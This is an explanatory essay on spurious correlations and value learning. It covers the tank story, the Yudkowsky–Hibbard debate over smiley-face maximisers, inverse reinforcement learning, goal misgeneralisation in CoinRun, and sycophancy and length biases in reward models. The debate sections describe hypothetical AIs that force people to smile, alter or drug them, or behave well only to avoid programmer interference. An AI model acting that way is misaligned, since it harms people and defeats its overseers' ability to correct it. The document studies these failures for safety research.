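Wan and colleagues avoid group labels by assuming instead that classes with many training pictures will have heat maps centred on the object, because those pictures are more varied. When a picture belongs to a rare class, they take the heat maps for the common classes that the network scores highest, favour those that are compact and connected, and train the rare class's map to resemble them. The assumption is plausible for varied photographs, but it can fail on a dataset like Waterbirds, where landbirds are the more common class and 95% of them are in a forest.

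### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature, as the classifier in the two-signal example had. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes to use what is already there. Its method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Keep every layer except the last, so that each picture $x$ becomes a fixed list of features $z(x)$.
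3. Train a new last layer on a small set $\hat{D}$ in which all groups are equally common.

The last step minimises the same logistic loss as in the two-signal example, with the features $z(x)$ as the signals. In a balanced set, the background predicts the label correctly only half the time, so putting weight on it no longer reduces the loss. The method needs group labels only for the small set, but that set must contain enough exceptions to balance the groups.

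Some independent evidence suggests that ordinary networks learn the intended features. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) successfully combined a corrected last layer with the features of an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds. But the claim that correcting the last layer is sufficient may be too strong. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard useful information before its last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers and report that this significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several datasets.

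*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edits a trained network instead. It reports that editing with ten cleaned samples substantially reduced a ResNet-34's dependence on the Waterbirds backgrounds, though someone still had to know what to clean.

### Have the newer methods improved much?

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) collects Waterbirds results for several methods. The table below compares some of them with the original 2019 scores. PDE (2023) and CPT (2024) use group labels. ElRep, from *Elastic Representation* (2025), is a training technique for reducing reliance on accidental features.

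| Method | Where the scores appeared | Group labels in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2019 paper | no | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Rare groups sampled more often | 2019 paper | yes | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 2019 paper | yes | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Group DRO | 2026 table | yes | 90.2% | 86.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 2026 table | no | 93.3% | 86.7% |
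| PDE with ElRep | 2026 table | yes | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| CPT | 2026 table | yes | 96.3% | 93.5% |

CPT's worst-group accuracy is only 2.1 points above the original score for group DRO, so most of the improvement over ordinary training came in 2019. CPT's main advantage is that it loses much less average accuracy. The two scores for group DRO differ by almost 5 points, more than the gap between many of the methods, so small differences in such tables mean little.

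The description "no group labels in training" can also mislead, because a method may still use them in validation. The 2026 table takes each network at the point in training when its worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, and measuring that requires group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) is clearer, stating whether each method uses group labels in training, validation or both. Sagawa and colleagues also admit that their validation set was more balanced than their training set, which makes choosing settings easier than it usually is in practice.

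Ordinary training on better-chosen data is one of the strongest competitors to specialised methods. Sampling the rare groups more often brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 88.0%, although on a language task it did slightly worse than ordinary training. *Elastic Representation* cites a 2022 comparison in which simple balancing of the groups did as well as the best specialised methods. Balancing Waterbirds by discarding pictures would leave 56 from each group, or 224 of the 4,795. According to *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), even balancing the classes, which needs no group labels, can help.

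*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) selects a tenth of the training pictures and trains on them in the ordinary way. It reports a 10.44% improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and a better result than group DRO. Adding 10.44 points to the 2019 score for ordinary training would give only about 74%, well below both group DRO scores in the table, so the paper's baseline scores must have been quite different.

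The difficulty of the training pictures matters as well as the proportions of the groups. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), ordinary training on a random selection of Waterbirds pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and including more exceptions raised it to 63.7%. With the same number from each group, choosing easy pictures gave 64.0%, while choosing difficult ones gave only 52.2%, cancelling the benefit of the extra exceptions.

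### Learning several rules and asking which is right

With all of these repairs, the network learns a single rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* introduced a two-stage method, DivDis, in 2022. The network first learns several rules that all fit the labelled examples but give different answers on new, unlabelled ones. A few labels for the new examples then show which rule to keep.

For the tank detector, the unlabelled examples could be the Pentagon's photographs. If one rule used brightness and another used tanks, they would give different answers for every tank in sunshine and every empty wood under cloud. A person could find out which rule was correct by labelling one of those photographs. Choosing such photographs deliberately is efficient, but choosing at random would also soon work. If the rules give different answers for half the photographs, the chance that five random labels all fail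 to separate them is one in 32.

Unlike group DRO, this doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance. The person only has to say whether there is a tank in the picture. DivDis does need new examples in which the cue doesn't match the label, because when the two match in every available photograph, the rules can disagree on those photographs only if one of them makes mistakes. The intended rule also has to be among those the network learns. If a network trained on the stars and moons learned one rule based on location and another based on the number of white pixels, neither would be about shape. If the new pictures varied both location and size, a few labels would at least show that both rules were wrong.

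## Why is the story used against teaching values by example?

Yudkowsky told the tank story to criticise Bill Hibbard's proposal for making superintelligent machines safe. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had suggested training such machines to recognise and value human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a machine might learn the wrong concept from its examples, as the tank network did, and then act on it with enormous power.

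### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard expected people to build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and machines much more intelligent than humans soon after. He didn't think rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being, could control them, because rules are ambiguous. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

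He proposed to give the machines values instead. People would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then build what these machines learned permanently into more complex machines as a reward signal. The reward would be positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward.

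Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to use those predictions as values. He warned against reducing the machines' values to a single number such as average human happiness, because a machine could then be rewarded for causing the deaths of unhappy people. So he had already noticed one way a machine might meet its target without doing what people wanted.

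### The argument in "Magical Categories"

A draft book chapter that Yudkowsky circulated in 2006 asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. His 2008 essay gives the reasoning at greater length. It amounts to roughly this:

1. Any practical set of labelled examples fits a vast number of concepts, which agree on the examples and differ elsewhere.
2. Which of these concepts an AI learns depends on its inductive bias, while which one is correct depends on what people want. The two may not match.
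3. The boundary of a concept such as "happy" or "good" depends on many human values, including considerations that never came up while people were labelling the examples.
4. A superintelligent AI will encounter, or make, things unlike any of the examples.
5. If its goal is to produce instances of the concept it learned, it will produce those that are easiest to make, whether or not people would accept them.
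6. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it will seem to work.

Therefore, people cannot safely teach an AI human values from labelled examples alone, even if it passes every test they can give it beforehand.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first two steps with a short list of training examples and a list of things that the AI meets later. The later list includes nanofactories, which are imagined machines that build objects molecule by molecule. He gives two ways of classifying everything on the lists, and the two rules in this table would produce them:

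| Items | Number | "A smiling human face" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: smiles | 3 | yes | yes |
| Training: frowns, cats, a boat and a car | 8 | no | no |
| Later: a smile | 1 | yes | yes |
| Later: frowns, cats, galaxies and nanofactories | 8 | no | no |
| Later: molecular smiley faces | 2 | no | yes |

Both rules classify all 11 training examples correctly. A person prefers the first because of what they want the AI to do. Someone sorting paintings might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky calls words such as "smile" and "good" magical categories when people expect a few examples to convey everything they want.

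### Three claims in one argument

The argument combines three claims, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The first claim is that the examples are ambiguous, as they were in the tank story. This is the best supported of the three claims, since the networks trained on stars and moons, radar images and chest X-rays all used an unintended rule that fit their training data. If ambiguity were the only problem, people could label some pictures of molecular smiley faces "not a smile" and train again. In an email of June 2006, Yudkowsky argued that this correction would come too late. A young AI can't make such faces, so nobody corrects it for making them, and once it can, people's frowns would be outweighed by a vast number of tiny smiles. His argument doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can label a drawing of something that doesn't exist yet. But they can label only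 the cases they have thought of, and according to the 2008 essay, nobody has imagined most of them.

Yudkowsky also claims that some of the information people would need to convey isn't in the labels. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end the treatment that kept her alive. Suppose someone trains an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody then was on life support, so the people labelling the pictures would never have to consider whether switching it off is murder, and their labels wouldn't reflect what they might have decided. The problem here is the missing information, not the learner's bias. The AI might learn about such questions from other sources, but not from those pictures.

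The remaining claim is that mistakes in a concept matter more when an AI pursues it as a goal than when it only classifies pictures. An ordinary classifier takes photographs as they come, so a mistake on one kind of picture matters only as often as that kind appears. An AI that tries to produce as many smiles as possible chooses its own cases, and it will prefer things it mistakes for smiles if those are easy to produce.

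A rough calculation shows how small the mistake could be. A human body contains about $7 \times 10^{27}$ atoms. If a molecular smiley face takes a million atoms, the atoms in one body would make $7 \times 10^{21}$ of them. If the AI valued each one at only a trillionth of a real smile, together they would still be worth as much to it as seven billion real smiles. This assumes the values of separate smiles add up. An AI that maximised the average would gain nothing by making more faces, but it could still gain by replacing discontented people with contented objects, if it counted the objects as people.

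Yudkowsky argues that even a perfect smile recogniser would not solve the problem, because the AI could force a human face into a permanent smile and make copies of it. The recogniser would still be using the feature its designers intended. The mistake would be treating smiles as the goal, when they are only a sign of happiness under ordinary conditions.

A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay added that the smiles a young AI could get by pleasing its programmers would be trivial compared with the number it could make later. If the AI understood this, its main reason for behaving well would be to keep the programmers from interfering.

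### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard answered the draft chapter in a series of emails. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never suggested using neural networks like the Army's, and that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea Hibbard had since revised. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser that was more accurate than a human and that molecular smiley faces would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's assumptions were contradictory, because he imagined an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face.

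Yudkowsky responded by distinguishing discrimination from classification. An AI discriminates between two pictures if it can tell that they are different, which is trivial because a computer only has to compare the pixels. It classifies them when it puts each one in a category. A superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley face from a person, but it might still count both as smiles. Similarly, a network that detected tanks would have seemed foolish to an army that wanted to detect weather.

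This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction, but Yudkowsky went too far when he also claimed that even a planet-sized network would have made the tank network's mistake if it had trained on the same photographs. He is right that a larger network gets no additional information about what the labels were supposed to mean. But a network's size and earlier training can change its bias, as BiT's better results on unusual photographs suggest, so the same labels don't guarantee the same mistake.

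Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took a middle position in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thought that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. He thought it could still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, and he agreed that this goal was too shallow. If Legg is right, designers could still give a very capable AI the wrong goal, even if it understands the difference between smiles and happiness.

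Hibbard had a better reply than the one about contradiction. People mostly agree on how to classify things, and he argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He accepted that people disagree about some cases, but thought they almost never disagree about what counts as a human. Rewarding agreement supplies some of the missing information that greater intelligence doesn't, because people can give the AI new labels when something new appears.

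Hibbard had already proposed a similar system two years earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), in which the AI would keep learning what happiness is. One set of learning processes would recognise humans and their happiness, and the people it currently recognised would reinforce it by agreeing with its judgements. Another set would learn how to act, with human happiness as its reward. The AI would give much more weight to long-term happiness than to immediate pleasure, and probably more to unhappiness than to happiness. It might also keep counting people who had died as maximally unhappy, so that it would have no reason to kill unhappy people.

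By June 2006 Hibbard had repudiated the idea of permanently fixing the recogniser, and he later wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between a fixed recogniser and one reinforced by human agreement. He argued that an AI with the second design could mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The AI's own recogniser also decides who counts as human, and therefore whose agreement it needs. An early mistake about who is human could then reinforce itself and make the problem worse.

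| Reply | Ambiguous examples | Questions that never arose | Seeking out cheap cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable recogniser can tell smileys from people | Helps only if it also classifies them as people would | No help | No help |
| Reward the recogniser for agreeing with people, and keep updating it | Helps where people agree and the AI asks them | Helps once people have decided | The AI may produce false agreement |
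| Value long-term happiness and count the dead | No help | No help | Removes some bad options that Hibbard foresaw |

Hibbard admitted a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). An AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would get the most reward by changing people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still thought the argument about smiley faces was wrong, and said his admission had made it moot. But the error he admitted also involves an AI finding an easy way to satisfy its goal, and it is harder to fix, because the altered people might really be satisfied and the AI would have classified everything correctly. A commenter on the 2008 essay had suggested a similar example, in which the AI drugs the water supply to make everyone content, and thought it made Yudkowsky's general point far better than smiley faces did.

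### How far the comparison with tanks holds

Whether a wood contains a tank is a question of fact, and the soldiers who parked the tanks know the answer. One photograph of a tank in sunshine would have distinguished the tank rule from the brightness rule, and everyone would have given it the same label. A label could also settle the case of the molecular smiley faces, since Hibbard is right that hardly anyone would call one a happy human.

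Additional labels can't settle the Schiavo case in the same way, because people may agree about a patient's condition and still disagree about what to do. Suppose that 60 of 100 people label ending such treatment "acceptable" and 40 label it "wrong". A classifier trained on their answers with the logistic loss does best by giving "acceptable" a probability of 60%. This describes the labellers accurately, but it doesn't establish who is right. Following the majority would itself be a moral choice, which the labels can't justify. Some of the 100 people might also change their minds after hearing the others' reasons. Hibbard partly recognised this in 2004, when he wrote that the details of a powerful machine's values were political questions for the public to settle.

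The tank story supports the claim about ambiguous examples well but has little bearing on moral disagreement. It also doesn't show what a powerful AI might do, since the tank network only sorted photographs and could not make new ones that were easier to classify as tanks.

The comparison makes the problem look harder than it is in one respect. The researchers in the story trained a single rule on a fixed set of photographs. A system that learned several rules, as DivDis does, could detect that "a smiling human face" and "anything shaped like a smile" give different answers for a molecular smiley face, and have a person choose between them. This would be safe only if the system checked with the person before acting and both rules were among those it had learned. On a moral question, it might also have to wait for people to decide.

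### Biased data or a wrong objective?

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen objects to using the tank story as a warning about AI safety. Branwen accepts that biased data cause real failures, but argues that the story exaggerates them and that people confuse them with a greater danger, an AI that optimises the wrong objective.

One good reason to rank the dangers this way is that using a system often produces the data needed to correct a biased training set. The Pentagon's tests produced the photographs that the researchers lacked. If the researchers had labelled enough of these and added them to the training set, brightness would no longer have predicted the answer. Use doesn't correct a wrong objective in this way. If an AI is rewarded for smiles and forces people to smile, its reward goes up, and further experience only makes it better at producing smiles. Branwen, discussing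 medical school admissions, makes the related point that a pattern can predict an outcome well without showing what would happen if someone acted on it. Smiles may predict happiness very well when nobody forces them, but that doesn't show that forcing people to smile would make them happy.

Self-correction works only if somebody notices the failure, though, and only if the damage is small enough to repair and people can still retrain the system. The pneumonia networks that learned to recognise the hospital did well on new images from the same hospitals, so ordinary use there might not have exposed the flaw. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the failure becomes visible only when the AI is too powerful for anyone to correct.

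The two dangers also overlap in Hibbard's proposal, because the AI learns its objective from examples, and biased examples would produce a wrong objective. Branwen's objection is a good reason not to treat the tank story as a model of the most serious failures, but it does not apply to much of Yudkowsky's argument, because the AI that copies real human smiles has no biased data to correct.

### Inferring values from behaviour

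If labels leave so much out, an AI might try to work out what people value by watching what they do. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward from behaviour instead of finding behaviour that earns a given reward. The inference is difficult because people don't always do what is best by their own values.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore describe a person by two things. A reward function $R$ says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour, with whatever biases the person has. The behaviour is the policy $\pi$, so

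$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. Many pairs of $p$ and $R$ produce the same $\pi$, much as 12 can be 3 times 4 or 2 times 6.

Imagine a man who always refuses a cigarette in the morning and always accepts one in the evening. At least five descriptions fit him perfectly:

| How he chooses | What he values | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| Always does what he values most | Refusing in the morning, smoking in the evening | Leave him alone |
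| Always does what he values least | Smoking in the morning, refusing in the evening | Reverse both habits |
| Does the same whatever he values | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chooses well in the morning and badly in the evening | Never smoking | Take away his evening cigarettes |
| Chooses badly in the morning and well in the evening | Smoking at every opportunity | Give him cigarettes in the morning |

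Most people would pick the fourth description, but another ten years of watching him would not show that it was right, because all five predict the same behaviour. This is worse than the tank problem, which one more photograph could have settled. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

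The possible harm is large. An action's regret is how much worse it turns out, by a person's real values, than the best available action. Using a theorem by other researchers, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an AI does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the greatest regret possible. For example, suppose an AI knows that one of its two options is worth +1 and the other −1, but not which is which. Choosing the wrong one gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, and no strategy does better in the worst case.

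Scientists usually deal with too many possible explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. They then show how to turn the simplest pair that fits someone's behaviour into an absurd one of nearly the same length:

1. Run the simplest pair's planner on its reward function, which gives the behaviour.
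2. Add a short instruction to always behave that way.
3. Set the value of everything to zero.

This produces the third description of the smoker. Short additions also produce the first two. Reversing both the planner and the reward turns the fourth description into the fifth. This makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite.

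These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that gave any chosen pair a very short description. They also show only that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest. Occam's razor would favour them over the pair people would consider reasonable only if that pair had a longer description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is noticeably longer, but don't prove it. One reason they give is that a realistic planner must include a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full description would have to explain why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and people, and even within one person.

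That argument has a gap. A realistic description of a person is long, but so is any program that reproduces the person's behaviour. If people do act on goals through limited and biased planning, a description in those terms might be the shortest. The absurd descriptions would each be a little longer, which can be enough to make them much less likely, because in the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor every additional bit of program halves the probability. Twenty additional bits would make a description about a million times less likely. But a difference of two or three bits between a set of values and its opposite would be a poor basis for deciding how to treat somebody.

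The argument might also seem to rule out finding the laws of physics, since a physicist could equally well propose that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that has happened since. Physicists find useful laws anyway. A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, explains why preferences are different. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one people use. But two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour, and an AI that tries to satisfy those preferences will still act differently depending on which account it accepts.

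Armstrong and Mindermann see a possible way around the problem. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number would be enough to infer the rest from data. Some methods already assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer a person's preferences and biases together.

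The smoker might also say that he wants to quit, but that is one more piece of behaviour, and a man who always did the opposite of what he valued might say it too. His statement is evidence of what he values only if the AI assumes that people usually know what they want and say so honestly. Hibbard's labels would provide a similar kind of assumption, since a person who labels a face "happy" tells the AI something it could not deduce from the behaviour alone. The result therefore means that observation can't replace labels without some other assumption, but it isn't an argument against using them.

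## Do systems trained on good behaviour learn the wrong goal?

Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that acts on what it has learned. Since 2021, researchers have trained small game-playing agents that competently pursue a goal nobody intended. Others have found that the networks that grade language models' answers use unintended standards. Still others have seen a language model's behaviour change broadly after training on one narrow kind of example.

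A system can learn the wrong goal for at least three reasons. The examples may be ambiguous, so that every label or reward is right but more than one goal fits them. Some of the labels may be wrong. Or the reward may favour something other than what the designers want. Only ambiguity matches the tank story, in which every photograph had the right label.

### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin, which is always at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin.

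This agent kept its skills in new conditions but used them for something else, whereas most systems that fail in new conditions stop doing anything useful. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, a term they took from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a formal definition. Let $R$ be the intended reward, for touching the coin, and $R'$ a reward for reaching the end of the level. $E$ is the set of training levels and $E'$ the set of new ones. An agent with policy $\pi$ has misgeneralised if

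$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E}, \qquad \pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'},$$

where $\pi^R$ is the best policy for $R$ and $\pi^{R'}$ the best policy for $R'$. In training, the agent behaves as either reward would require. In the new levels, it behaves as only $R'$ would.

Armstrong and colleagues trained their own agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that always moved right, with random jumps and drops, got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a control in which the experimenters made the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had been running into coins by chance.

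Koch and colleagues found that "reach the end of the level" doesn't describe every part of the agent equally well. One part chooses the moves and another estimates how much reward will follow. The estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the estimate was highest just before the wall. "Move right" therefore better describes how the agent chooses moves, while "get to the wall" better describes its estimate of reward.

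The cause was ambiguity, as in the tank story. The reward was correct in every training level, but every level was consistent with both goals.

### How many exceptions are enough?

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the agents ran to the end without it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. These results are more encouraging than those of the experiments on simplicity bias, where a few exceptions were not enough.

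Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, summarise the CoinRun result as showing that 2% is enough to prevent the failure. In their own games, a mouse in a maze sometimes needed many more exceptions:

| Game | Most training levels | Unintended goal | Exceptions needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Reach the end | 2%, the smallest share tried |
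| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the last game, the mouse needs keys to open the chests that earn the reward, so collecting keys is useful in training. It becomes a mistake only when there are far more keys than chests.

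Training may fail to correct an agent that goes wrong only in rare cases, because ordinary training maximises the average reward. Suppose the maximum reward in a level is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. Always running to the corner then lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce an agent that seeks the cheese or one that runs to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, but their theorem doesn't show that the wrong goal is likely, because it leaves out the inductive bias that decides between the two.

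Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earns there. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in 99 levels and about 1 in the hundredth. Its average regret is only 0.01, but minimising the largest regret rules out this behaviour. The method resembles group DRO but doesn't need labelled groups. Instead, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels in which the agent has high regret and gives it more of them.

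With the cheese in the corner, every tested version of this method worked with 1% exceptions. The most flexible version worked in all three mazes when it was given the best possible reward for every level, at every tested share of exceptions down to one in 100,000. But when it had to estimate that reward from the agent's past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. If there are no exceptions, as in the tank story, the adversary has to be able to create some, and it needs a correct reward for the levels it creates. A simulated maze can supply that reward automatically, but in Yudkowsky's examples nobody has yet decided what the right answer is.

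Armstrong and colleagues tried a method closer to DivDis. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, receiving no reward, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for the coin. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After some further training in the new levels with the coin reward, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no help from a person, got it 65.42% of the time.

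So a single answer from a person can help a lot, as the tank example suggested. But the algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard to check, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the ordinary agent, it had also practised in the new conditions.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers train modern language models in several stages, often with a different aim in each. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much simpler version of this. They trained agents in a maze to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent to reach another object. This gave 108 agents. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

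The agents never had to compare objects during training, so nothing in training determined what they should do when given two. Their preferences were still fairly consistent. A single score for each object was enough to predict which of two an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Koch and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. The pictures and networks differed, so neither result is a general rule about whether agents follow shape or colour.

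Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even for features that the second goal didn't include. If both goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned much less about the new feature, which is similar to gradient starvation. Swapping the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences. Mazes with coloured shapes are very different from language models, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that the last set of examples alone determines a system's goals.

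### How a reward model learns from pairs

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers often rely on people's judgements instead. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a network, called a reward model, on these judgements, then use its scores to train another model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

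*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula. If the reward model scores two answers $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

Suppose a simple reward model scores answers only on correctness and length. It adds $a$ points for a correct answer and $b$ points for every hundred words. Half the training pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer of equal length, and people choose the correct one 90% of the time. In the other half, both answers are correct but one is 100 words longer, and people choose the longer one 70% of the time. The best-fitting values are $a = \log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ and $b = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

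| Answer | Points for correctness | Points for length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Wrong, 400 words | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Wrong, 1,000 words | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The reward model fits every choice as well as possible, but it scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one, a comparison that never appeared in training. A language model trained on these scores can gain the 2.2 points for correctness only once, but it can gain another 0.85 for every hundred words it adds. The length cue is therefore more harmful here than in a classifier, because the language model can produce an unlimited amount of the cue itself.

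If people chose the longer answers because they explained more, the labels were right, but the examples were ambiguous because length and explanation went together. If people were merely impressed by length, the labels were wrong. Either way, the language model then trains on a flawed reward. The reward model's failure can therefore begin with ambiguous examples, as the tank network's did, but the language model's failure is different because the model does what it is rewarded for.

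An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* shows how ambiguity alone can mislead a system. A traveller called Alice has preferences with weights of −5 for a stop, −3 for a night flight and −1 for each unit of cost. An assistant sees her choose twice, without error, and both times she takes a direct night flight over flights with a stop. Her choices also fit weights of −5, +2 and +1, which would mean that she likes expensive night flights. Suppose the assistant learns these weights, and she can now choose between a direct day flight costing 4 units and a direct night flight costing 9. Her real scores for them are −4 and −12, but the assistant scores them 4 and 11, so it books the night flight, which she likes less.

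### What reward models have learned to prefer

Reward models pick up other cues besides length. *Debiasing Reward Models* also examines paragraph count, exclamation marks, bold text, and the number of words the answer shares with the question.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available. They prepared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

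All five models were biased, but not in the same direction. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, apparently because it was longer. Several newer models penalised padding, sometimes so heavily that they preferred the short wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

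The models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before some of the answers. A wrong answer should score higher when it expresses doubt, but every model scored the confident version significantly higher. When the correct answer contained the phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

A preference for agreement, called sycophancy, is harder to measure, because agreeing with the user is often right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) therefore uses questions that contain a mistake. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. For a significant share of the questions, the answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average. The results were similar across several datasets and reward model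 designs.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) traces one such preference to the labels. It uses a reward model that adds up points for named behaviours, so anyone can read how much each one counts. The researchers fitted it to choices made by Gemma, a Google language model, guided by a constitution for Claude, Anthropic's language model. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave positive points for it. The labels were wrong, rather than the examples ambiguous, because Gemma's choices departed from the constitution they were meant to follow. Since the reward model scores sycophancy separately, the researchers could turn its points into a penalty. This substantially reduced the difference between the ratings given to the same text when the user claimed to like it and when they claimed to dislike it.

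### Removing one bias and gaining another

Most reward models don't have a separate number for each behaviour. Fein and colleagues looked for one inside the network, where each answer is represented by a long list of numbers $h$. They averaged these lists over padded answers and over concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that corresponds to padding. They then removed that direction from every answer before scoring it:

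$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

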